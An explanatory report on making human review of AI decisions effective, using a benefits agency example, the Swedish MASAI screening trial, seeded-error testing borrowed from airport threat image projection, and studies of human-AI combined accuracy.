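Many systems attach a confidence level to each output, and an agency short of staff will be tempted to send only the low-confidence cases to handlers. In an invented example, software recommends 3,000 refusals a week, and 150 of them (5%) are wrong. It marks 600 refusals as low-confidence, and 90 of these are wrong. If handlers review only those 600, they have far fewer cases to check, but they never see the 60 errors among the 2,400 high-confidence refusals.

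| Process | Refusals reviewed | Hours a week | Reviewers | Wrong refusals that reach a handler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every refusal, 20 minutes each | 3,000 | 1,000 | 33 | 150 |
| Every refusal, 3 minutes each | 3,000 | 150 | 5 | 150, with little chance of being noticed |
| Low-confidence refusals only | 600 | 200 | 7 | 90 |
| Low-confidence refusals and 300 random others | 900 | 300 | 10 | About 98 |

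Reviewing only low-confidence refusals saves 800 hours a week, and reviewers find three times as many errors per hour. However, 60 wrong refusals a week, or more than 3,000 a year, go out without anyone reading them.

The warehouse worker's refusal would be one of them. The database shows ten months, the rule requires twelve, and the sum is simple, so the software reports high confidence. A confidence score usually reflects how clearly the available data point to a result, and gives little indication of whether the data are complete.

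The agency would also have no way to discover the problem. It would override the software only in low-confidence cases, so in its statistics the software would appear to make errors only in those cases. Appeals would reveal only some of the other errors.

The agency can measure the errors it is missing by checking a random sample of high-confidence refusals. This would take about three more reviewers. A weekly sample of 300 would typically include seven or eight wrong refusals, so it would correct few errors directly. After four weeks, handlers would have checked 1,200 refusals. If they caught all 30 or so errors, the agency could put the error rate at 2.5%, give or take 0.9 percentage points.

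The estimate will be too low if handlers miss errors in the sample. If they noticed 60% of the errors, they would report a rate of 1.5%, so the most careful readers should check the sample and have the most time to do it. The sample also has to be random, because handlers who pick the files themselves will choose ones that look odd and pass over errors the AI made with high confidence, which look ordinary.

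Once the agency knows from the sample what the errors have in common, it can write a rule that sends similar cases to a handler. If most of the errors involve employers that report pay late, the rule could cover every refusal where the applicant is within three months of qualifying. The warehouse worker's claim would then go to a handler whatever its confidence score. Any refusal that is still issued without a handler reading it has to meet the GDPR's conditions for solely automated decisions.

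### The file first, the recommendation afterwards

Because of anchoring, it matters whether the handler sees the evidence or the recommendation first. The agency could show the handler the form, the payslips and the database record, ask how many months the applicant worked, and display the recommendation only after the handler has entered a number. A handler who has just counted twelve months will notice if the system recommends a refusal based on ten months.

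Research on shopping supports this order. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews swayed people's attitudes and purchase intentions more when they appeared before the users' reviews than after. The users' reviews had about the same influence in either position. Deciding a benefit claim is very different from choosing a product, but handlers would also read a machine's short conclusion alongside messier human evidence.

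People are also less likely to adopt the AI's answer when they are confident in their own. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 answers to visual puzzles in which a participant had first disagreed with the AI. Each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer. The analysis was exploratory and covered only 27 people. Confident people may keep a wrong answer as well as a right one, so a handler who has misread the payslips may not correct the mistake.

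A trial with doctors gives the idea less support. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with the doctor's. Some doctors saw the model's analysis before giving their own, and others afterwards. The first group scored 85% and the second 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Doctors using only conventional resources scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored about nine percentage points higher than those who saw it afterwards.

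The model alone scored higher than the doctors did without it, so being drawn towards its answers usually helped them. Judging first is meant to protect against the cases in which the system is wrong, and the trial used the model's genuine answers rather than planted mistakes. The result is therefore less of a problem for the agency than it may seem. An agency with very accurate software and inexperienced handlers might reasonably prefer to show them the software's output first. For refusals, where a missed error seriously harms the applicant, handlers should judge the file before they see the output.

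The order also affected the model. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases and found that the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor had answered first, but in only 3% when the model went first. The agency should therefore keep the handler's provisional answer out of the software's input, because the software may otherwise repeat that answer instead of giving an independent second opinion.

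### Prompts and explanations

Making someone commit to an answer is one kind of "cognitive forcing", which interrupts quick acceptance so that people have to think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". Other kinds include delaying the AI's suggestion and asking the user why it might be wrong.

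The experiment *To Trust or to Think* (2021) measured how much this helps. Online participants in the United States looked at pictures of meals and chose one ingredient to replace so that the meal had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some designs showed its suggestion with an explanation, some forced people to reflect, and one offered no AI. The analysis covered 199 people, each of whom tried two designs.

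| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forced reflection more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected, without reducing their overall accuracy. But people without the AI correctly answered 49% of the questions it got wrong, so even with the prompts to reflect, many participants accepted AI errors they would probably have avoided alone.

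On the full task, which included choosing a good replacement, forced reflection clearly helped only people who enjoy demanding thinking. The improvement for the others was too small to distinguish from chance. People also found these designs more complex, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* notes that the most effective ones tend to feel frustrating or cumbersome. A handler who sees the same prompt 90 times a week will look for the quickest way past it.

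Forcing reviewers to think harder can fail. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots that reviews this research, three such interventions did not reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 participants assessing the risk of violence in psychiatry. A prompt to think harder achieves little if the reviewer has no further information to consider, but the benefits handler is better placed because the payslips are in the file.

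Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing, as the experiments with radiologists showed. *AI Watchdog* reports five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. If the agency's software shows a month-by-month list of the contributions it counted next to the payslips, a handler can spot two blank months in seconds, whereas checking "eligibility score 31" takes at least as much effort as working out eligibility alone.

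### Independent second readers

The agency could also have two handlers read each file separately. Suppose each catches 60% of wrong refusals and wrongly overturns 5% of correct ones, and their mistakes are independent. Their combined error rates depend on what happens when the two handlers disagree.

| Rule | Wrong refusals corrected | Correct refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|
| One handler decides | 60% | 5% |
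| Either of two can overturn | 84% | 9.75% |
| Both must agree to overturn | 36% | 0.25% |
| A third handler settles disagreements | 65% | 0.7% |

With 150 wrong refusals among 3,000, a single handler would leave about 203 wrong decisions, including new wrongful grants. The version with a third handler would leave about 73, but it would take about 2,100 hours a week because every file needs two readings and about 340 need a third. Few agencies could pay for that on every file, but it suits the random sample, where accuracy matters most.

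The calculation holds only if the readers are independent. Two handlers who have both seen "refuse" are likely to miss the same errors. The draft standard has a clause on "reviewer independence mechanisms" in its part on remote biometric identification, the only use for which the AI Act requires two people.

The AI system can itself be one of the readers. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD added AI to the usual pair of radiologists reading mammograms. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists could not see the AI's result, and that an image with a high enough risk score went to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and called back 4% fewer women.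 The gain in detection was small, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives a range of uncertainty from no difference to 9% more. Still, the arrangement replaced half the human reading without a loss of detection by keeping the two judgements apart until both were complete.

### The Swedish MASAI trial

Sweden also ran the most thorough test of a complete review process with AI. In the MASAI trial, software determined how many radiologists would read each mammogram, but at least one read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites in south-west Sweden to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each examination (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

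In the AI group, the process had these steps:

1. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. The software's marks on suspicious areas stayed hidden, and the radiologists had instructions to switch them on only at the end of their reading.
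4. The software flagged roughly the top 1% as extra-high risk. Radiologists were to call these women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
5. Radiologists could send difficult cases to a meeting at which two of them decided together.

Sixteen radiologists took part, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's images to read. This prevented the radiologists keenest on AI from reading all the AI cases.

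| Result | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

Despite the 44% cut in readings, the radiologists found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Screening can find slow tumours that would never have caused trouble, so finding more cancers is not always a benefit. The extra cancers here were mostly small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and detection of the mildest kind of pre-invasive cancer did not increase.

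The final result was the rate of interval cancers, which appear between screenings. A rise would have meant that the lighter reading was missing tumours. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, followed the women for two years and found that the rate with AI was no worse than without it, within a margin set in advance. Of all the cancers found at screening or in the interval afterwards, AI-supported screening detected 338 of 420 (80.5%) and standard screening 262 of 355 (73.8%).

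Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases" and 12% fewer interval cancers. The second claim is stronger than the evidence, since the difference between 82 and 93 interval cancers could well be chance. The trial showed that the process was safe by this measure and found more cancers, a good result for little more than half the reading. Sánchez points out that none of the analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis. The trial also covered only one country, one AI system and one make of mammography machine, so results may differ elsewhere. Routine programmes have reported similar gains, though without random assignment. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a German study of 463,094 women in which screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and the share called back stayed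 about the same.

The radiologists were not rubber-stamping. The software gave 655 examinations its strongest warning, extra-high risk. The radiologists had instructions to call these women back but did so in only 38.9% of cases. The false alarm rate stayed level.

Not every part of this design would suit a benefits agency. The researchers deliberately showed radiologists the risk score early, to make them more alert when cancer was likely and less prone to false alarms when it was not. Doing the same with the warehouse worker's refusal would be risky, because a high confidence score would make the handler less alert to the kind of error that needs catching. Radiologists also learn from a biopsy whether they were right, but the agency may never hear from a wrongly refused applicant again.

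Two features of the radiology process do carry over to the agency. First, the software directed more human attention to some cases, but people still read the rest. The agency could imitate this by spending five minutes checking every refusal and a further 15 minutes on each of the 600 doubtful ones, which would take 400 hours a week, or about 13 reviewers. Second, the radiologist looked at each case before seeing the software's detailed marks.

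### Overriding and stopping the system

The draft standard has separate clauses on disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it and bringing the system to a safe state. At the agency, disregarding could mean deciding a claim without using the recommendation. Overriding would replace a refusal with a grant before the letter goes out. Reversing would undo a refusal that has taken effect, and should include paying the arrears without waiting for an appeal.

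The agency needs to assign each of these powers to someone. A handler should be able to disregard or override any recommendation without anyone else's approval. The agency might give the power to reverse past decisions to a senior handler, because it involves back payments, and the stop control to a supervisor who is on duty whenever the software runs. The system stops in a safe state if pending claims wait for staff. If they lapsed instead, stopping the software would in effect refuse every pending claim.

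AESIA wants a mechanism for immediate deactivation, whether a person approves each decision or checks afterwards, and a continuity plan so that the service can recover. The agency using the system should rehearse both, because a supervisor who has never stopped the software and does not know who would process the claims will hesitate when a fault such as a broken database link requires a shutdown.

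The agency could ask reviewers for one short reason whether they approve or override, to avoid the imbalance that discouraged Polish counsellors from making changes. Reviewers would choose the reason from a list that fits real errors, such as "employer's record incomplete", and could add a note.

### Recording, escalating and learning from errors

AESIA recommends recording both what the system proposed or did and what the responsible person finally did. If the agency stored only the outcome, the warehouse worker's claim would look like any other grant, and nobody could tell that the software had been wrong. A useful entry would also hold the handler's provisional answer:

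| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System's proposal | Refuse: 10 of 12 months, high confidence |
| Why a handler saw it | Random sample |
| Handler's answer before seeing the proposal | Eligible: 12 months |
| Final decision | Grant |
| Reason | Employer's record incomplete |
| Handler, software version, time spent on the file | Filled in automatically |

The provisional answer shows whether handlers change their minds once they see the recommendation. If many handlers count twelve months but confirm a refusal after the system recommends it, the agency has found automation bias in its own office. Part 1 of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a companion draft on logging, covers the system's part of these records. It went to the national standards bodies for comment in May.

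Handlers also need to know when a problem affects more than one file. The agency could set a trigger, such as three wrong refusals in a week involving the same employer. The supervisor would then hold all pending refusals involving that employer and ask a technician to check the data. AESIA suggests a governance group that includes managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors. Such a group is sensible for deciding whether to suspend the system, but too slow for a claim due tomorrow. A handler who is unsure about a single case should be able to ask a senior colleague the same day, without the time counting against a target.

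After a handler corrects a claim, the agency should search for past refusals with the same cause, reverse the wrong ones and fix the source of the error. In this example, it could ask employers to report pay sooner, or have the software check for missing months before making a recommendation. It should also tell the provider about the error, since other agencies may be using the same product. After each major update, it should enlarge the random sample for a few weeks, because the new version may make different mistakes.

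Reviewers also need to hear about errors. In the Swedish trial, AI-supported screening found 20% more cancers than standard screening among the first 80,000 women and 29% more in the full group. Hernström and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the radiologists may have been learning, partly from the examinations of women they had called back. Benefits handlers don't learn how their decisions turned out unless the agency arranges it. A monthly list of the refusals they approved that were later overturned on appeal, with the evidence they missed, would be a cheap substitute.

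## How can one tell whether reviewers are really checking?

The most direct test is to give reviewers some outputs that the tester knows are wrong and count how many they correct. An organisation can also ask a second person to re-examine a random sample of real decisions without seeing the first reviewer's answer. Override rates, review times, written reasons and appeals are easier to collect, but careful and careless reviewers can look the same on these measures.

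### Six measures and how they mislead

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | How often reviewers change an output | A low rate can mean an accurate system or inattentive reviewers |
| Time per case | Reviews too short to cover the evidence | Someone can leave a file open without reading it |
| Written reasons | Whether the reviewer used facts from the file | Staff can paste in a plausible reason after deciding |
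| Reversals on appeal | Some of the errors that reviewers missed | Most people never appeal, and nobody appeals against a wrongful grant |
| Blind re-review | Errors in real decisions | The second reader can also be wrong, and rare errors require large samples |
| Seeded errors | The share of known errors that reviewers catch | Planted errors may be easier than real ones, and people may try harder in a test |

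Real deployments showed that an override rate means little without an estimate of the system's error rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. That is a fair conclusion over thousands of cases but not over fifty, because if a system is wrong 1% of the time, there is about a 60% chance that 50 outputs contain no errors and the reviewer has nothing to override.

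Review time is a similarly weak measure. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-written brief. One checks it against the sources for 34 minutes and corrects two wrong figures, while the other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes. If only time is measured, the second analyst looks better. Likewise, if a benefits agency's median review time falls from 20 minutes to eight, its handlers may have a better screen or may have stopped opening the payslips.

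Written reasons are more useful when they contain something that the recommendation did not. Unlike "reviewed and agreed", a note such as "Payslips show two months missing from the database" suggests that the handler opened the file. But a language model with access to the file can write such a note in seconds, so an auditor still has to look at some of the cases. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining figures with such case reviews, partly because a high correction rate does not necessarily indicate good oversight. It also warns against judging a complaints process by the number of complaints it receives, since people may not know the procedure or may fear that using it will count against them.

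### Reading real decisions a second time

A blind re-review can measure the share of real errors that reviewers catch. Suppose handlers review 10,000 refusals recommended by an AI system, override 300 and confirm 9,700. Senior handlers then re-examine all 300 overrides and a random sample of 500 confirmed refusals, without seeing the recommendation or the first handler's decision. They agree with 240 of the overrides and find that ten of the 500 confirmed refusals were wrong.

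Ten in 500 is 2%, which implies about 194 wrong refusals among the 9,700. The handlers therefore caught about 240 of 434 errors, or 55%. They also overrode 60 correct refusals, a false override rate of about 0.6%.

The estimate is rough because it depends on ten missed errors. Allowing for chance in the sample, the catch rate could be from about 40% to 69%. To find 50 missed errors, the senior handlers would have to read about 2,500 files, which would take more than 800 hours at 20 minutes each.

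Finding no errors is also weaker evidence than it seems. Lijo uses a standard statistical rule to show how many cases must be audited without finding an error to certify a low error rate. If the senior handlers re-examined 300 confirmed refusals and found nothing wrong, the agency could say with 95% confidence only that no more than 1% of all confirmed refusals were wrong.

### How to plant an error

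Seeding errors avoids the long search because the tester decides where the errors are. At the benefits agency, a tester could take an old claim from someone who qualified, remove two months from the database record and let the software recommend refusal. The payslips stay in the file, so a handler who compares them with the record can catch the error.

Good seeded errors are hard to make. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers with 100 errors planted in psychology papers. The first errors were so basic that the models found them too easily, and making better ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. The missing months at the benefits agency are an error of omission, which is hard to spot because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

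A test also needs correct outputs, or a handler could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), another test of AI reviewers, included a clean copy of each paper to count false alarms. It graded the errors as subtle, clear or blatant and spread them over several copies so that no copy contained an implausible number of errors. Its planted errors may still differ from those that occur naturally. An agency can make its planted errors more realistic by copying ones found through appeals and re-reviews, but it cannot copy kinds of error that nobody has noticed.

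The share of planted errors that reviewers catch depends strongly on how hard the errors are to spot, so an organisation could inflate it by planting larger ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the errors when the rating was two points off and 55% when it was four points off.

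Testers should count changed decisions as well as expressions of doubt, because a handler who tells the tester that a refusal "looked odd" but still confirms it has not helped the applicant. In the same experiment, experts revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right, a much smaller difference than in their stated agreement.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

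AESIA would confine its "forced error" mode to test environments, because a handler could miss an error planted in a live system and, for example, send a real applicant a mistaken refusal letter. Deployers would use the mode before launch and for training, with data and cases like those in live use.

Airports test screeners during live work by planting fake threats. Threat image projection software inserts an X-ray picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, or shows a stored image of a whole bag containing one. Screeners get no warning before a fake appears, but a message afterwards tells them whether they caught it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) requires the system to keep each screener's results for at least 12 months, and requires an individual performance evaluation every six months.

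A test environment shows whether reviewers can recognise an error when they expect one, while live seeding shows how often they notice one on an ordinary shift. Live seeding is safer at an airport than at a benefits agency because the seeded gun exists only in the image. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied an airport where screeners who spotted a fake threat then had to examine the bag again without it.

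A benefits agency could imitate this with fictitious applicants and software that blocks any letter or payment to them. A missed error would then harm nobody unless the block failed. But a handler would spend 20 minutes on an invented applicant while a real one waited, and might dismiss a strange but genuine file as another test. An agency that has not proved it can keep planted cases out of the real process should follow AESIA's advice.

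### Forty errors out of fifty

Suppose the agency plants 50 errors and its handlers catch 40. The estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 67% to 89%, so the test cannot show whether the team met a target of 75%. Catching 400 out of 500 would give the same estimate with an interval of about 76% to 83%.

The interval accounts only for chance, not for planted errors that are too easy or handlers who tried harder than usual. The team's average can also hide one person who misses nearly every error.

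Scores for individuals require far more data. A handler who catches eight errors out of ten has an estimated catch rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 94%. Buser and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million fake images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. If the images were not too easy, about 100 per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. The researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average, if a score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining.

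At that airport, 2.9% of bag images contained a fake. If a benefits handler reads 90 files a week and 2% are planted, the handler will take more than a year to see 100 planted files. The agency can use its results sooner to judge the team or compare two screen designs, but it should not discipline someone for missing three of ten planted errors.

### When reviewers know it is a test

A reviewer who knows that a test is under way has a reason to open every document. The test may also allow more time than the reviewer gets on a normal day, and errors are usually much more common in it than in live work. Since rare errors may be easier to miss, a test in which one output in five is wrong could overstate the share of errors the reviewer would catch from a system that errs in one case in 50.

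An experiment by Lijo illustrates how much expectations can affect checking, although the reviewer was an AI model. When told that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. Announcing a test can make human reviewers check more, because they then expect errors.

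Even live seeding can overstate how often reviewers catch errors. Airports also run covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a real prohibited item through security. Buser and colleagues found that screeners detected 79% of the real items in 1,184 such tests, a lower share than for the fake images. The screeners knew that the system monitored them, but not when a fake image would appear. Earlier research at another airport found that about a third of the fake images looked unrealistic.

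The scores were still informative, because screeners who did better on the fakes also did better in the covert tests. The agency can therefore use seeded errors to check whether its handlers are improving, but it should be careful about telling the public that handlers catch 80% of wrong refusals. Average scores at the airport also rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell whether screeners had improved at their work or become more familiar with the images.

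### Separating skill from suspicion

A reviewer can raise the catch rate by getting better at recognising errors or by rejecting more outputs. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, distinguishes between the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using it for human oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. In their terms, sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and response bias is how readily the person reports an error given the same evidence.

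*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives formulas for applying the theory to people who check AI output. With the terms used for human review, they are:

sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false override rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve: 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 5% becomes −1.64. A higher criterion means that the reviewer needs stronger evidence before overriding. Three invented teams show the difference:

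| Team | Catch rate | False override rate | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| B | 80% | 30% | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| C | 60% | 1.3% | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Teams A and B catch the same share of errors, but B does it by rejecting nearly a third of the correct outputs. More training in reading payslips might help B. Team C catches fewer errors than A, although it is just as good at distinguishing correct outputs from incorrect ones, so its manager may need to stop criticising overrides.

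The best criterion depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If 5% of recommended refusals are wrong, correct ones are 19 times as common. If a wrongful refusal does five times as much harm as a wrongful grant, the handler should override the refusal when the evidence is at least 3.8 (19 ÷ 5) times as likely to appear in a wrong refusal as in a correct one. Payslips for the missing months easily meet that standard, but a vague feeling that the applicant is honest probably does not.

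The formulas don't work when someone catches every error or none, which often happens in short tests. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the total number of errors, so ten out of ten counts as about 95%. Airports often lack a false alarm rate. The system that Buser and colleagues studied could not supply one, partly because screeners also stop bags for ordinary reasons such as large bottles of liquid. Hofer and Schwaninger recommend using measures of sensitivity rather than the hit rate alone for threat image projection and for certifying screeners.

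Discrimination is harder to test this way because, as Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out, the tester must first choose a standard of fairness. Without one, nobody can say whether a reviewer who accepted an output missed an error.

### Checklists and experiments

In a 2025 paper comparing checklists and experiments as ways to test compliance, Langer and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a complete checklist. It might have to cover a reviewer's specific skills or the maximum length of a shift. The credit officer who accepted the translator's refusal after thirty seconds could easily pass a checklist that covered training, awareness of automation bias and a stop button.

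An experiment would measure whether officers detect errors, step in when necessary and override correctly. It can also compare designs, for example by giving two groups of officers different explanations. However, it costs money and requires someone who knows how to run experiments with people, and it is unclear whether it would have to be repeated after a software update or a change of staff.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods by starting with the checklist and running an experiment if the result is unclear. This would save money, but an office that rubber-stamps decisions can pass the checklist with perfect paperwork and never face the experiment. It would be safer to require a small seeded test wherever a missed error could do serious harm. The draft European standard on human oversight has a clause called "Testing for automation bias", but DIN's table of contents does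 not show what kind of test it requires.

Langer and colleagues warn that without agreed standards, a company could justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one. A bank should therefore choose the mix of errors, the size of the test and the target before it sees the results.

### What an authority could ask for

An obvious place to start is the logs that the AI Act requires, though they are better evidence that a review didn't happen than that it did. If a log shows that a handler opened a recommendation at 10:02, never opened the payslips and confirmed the refusal at 10:03, the agency would struggle to argue that the handler had reviewed the case. If another handler opened every document and took 20 minutes, the log still can't show what the handler read or thought, whether the decision was right, or whether a manager had told the team to stop overriding recommendations.

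An authority that wanted more than logs could ask the agency for:

- **Its procedure:** AESIA suggests that deployers document how much autonomy the system has and how people supervise it, and that providers describe the forced error mode in their manuals.
- **Every seeded test since launch:** the planted errors, the catch rate and the false override rate, including the tests that went badly.
- **Caseloads and review times:** with a measurement of how long a careful review takes.
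- **Overrides and attempted overrides:** *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends checking whether reviewers were actually able to change outcomes.
- **A random sample of files:** chosen by the authority, for its own experts to re-examine blind.
- **Changes after poor results:** such as smaller caseloads or a redesigned screen.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a template that auditors and regulators could use to examine an oversight procedure. It records what each overseer monitors, how often, and when they should step in. When the researchers filled it in for a hiring system, they noticed that two overseers might each leave the job to the other.

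The AI Act does not expressly require a deployer to know its reviewers' catch rate, so an agency could reply that it has never measured one. But the EDPS describes effective oversight as involvement with "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes", and an agency with no evidence about outcomes cannot show that its oversight has such an impact.

### Who would run the tests

The provider is well placed to build the test mode and try it before the sale, but it does not control the caseload or bonuses at the agency that buys the software. The agency can test its own staff under normal conditions, preferably through an audit team that does not answer to the reviewers' manager. Both benefit from a good result, which is a reason to involve an outside auditor or the authority in at least some tests.

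No AI or data protection authority seems to have published a seeded-error test of reviewers at a bank, employer or benefits agency. Market surveillance authorities have had no reason to run one, because the AI Act's oversight duties do not yet apply to these uses. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, finds that most independent evaluations of oversight were done under simulated conditions.

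Aviation authorities are much further ahead. European Commission rules require them to check regularly that airports have set up threat image projection correctly, with realistic and up-to-date images. Staff who operate X-ray equipment must be recertified at least every three years, based on a standard image test and their performance at work. In the UK, the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library* lists the fake images approved for use on screening equipment. An AI authority could likewise keep a confidential set of credit or benefit cases with planted errors, so that organisations could not choose easy errors for their own tests.

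## Is review worth requiring when the system is more accurate than the reviewer?

If the only aim is to reduce errors, requiring a person to approve every output of a more accurate system will often do harm. Review can still help when the reviewer has information that the system lacks or makes different mistakes. Some reasons for involving a person do not depend on accuracy, but few of them require someone to check every case.

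### A system that outperforms doctors

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study, published in *Science* on 22 October, that compared an AI system with general physicians on simulated cases. The system, MAI-DxO, starts without a tidy summary of the patient. It chooses questions, orders tests one after another and updates its working diagnosis as the results arrive, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

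Microsoft's AI diagnostic system found the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and the internet, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the doctors worked individually, so the study did not compare the system with teams of specialists, and that simulated cases cannot show whether patients would be better off. A study at a Boston hospital is planned.

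The doctors and the system worked separately, so the results do not show how well a doctor would review the system's diagnoses. A doctor who replaced every diagnosis with their own would cut accuracy on the hard cases from 83% to 36%. But a reviewer can keep most diagnoses and change only those that do not fit the test results. A doctor who wrongly overruled 5% of the system's correct diagnoses would need to correct about a quarter of its wrong ones to keep accuracy at 83%.

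A reviewer who is less accurate than the system can still improve on its decisions. In the Beijing knee experiment, clinicians made more mistakes than the AI when they worked alone, but fewer than the AI when they reviewed its output. However, they only had to decide whether a ligament was torn, so rejecting a wrong answer left them with the right one. A doctor who rightly rejects a rare diagnosis still has to find the correct one among hundreds, and may choose another wrong one.

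### What the experiments show on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results use Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in average performance in standard deviations so researchers can compare tasks scored in different ways. A negative figure means the combination did worse.

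| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content such as text or images | +0.19 (could be chance) |

AI usually improved people's results, but when the AI was more accurate than the people, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. One set of experiments used the same screen design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

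More than 95% of the systems in the analysis left the final decision to a person, as an approval rule does. So a bank that requires officers' approval for the recommendations of a more accurate system is in the situation with the largest average loss. But results varied widely, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that there was no overall effect in either direction when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023. The analysis also did not test whether it helps when reviewers have information the AI lacks, which is the main reason to expect a benefits handler to improve decisions.

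The loss persists with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models, using almost entirely different studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53). In the much smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although the analysis cannot show that dividing the task caused the difference. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

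There are exceptions. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, and that the skill that mattered was asking for the right things, checking for errors and relying on the AI to the right degree. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the advantage may not carry over to one that is much better than its user. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI models outperformed groups of only one kind, because their errors differed and cancelled out. This shows that adding a weaker judge to a stronger one can improve accuracy, although pooling many opinions differs from having one doctor approve an answer already on the screen.

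### The case against relying on a reviewer

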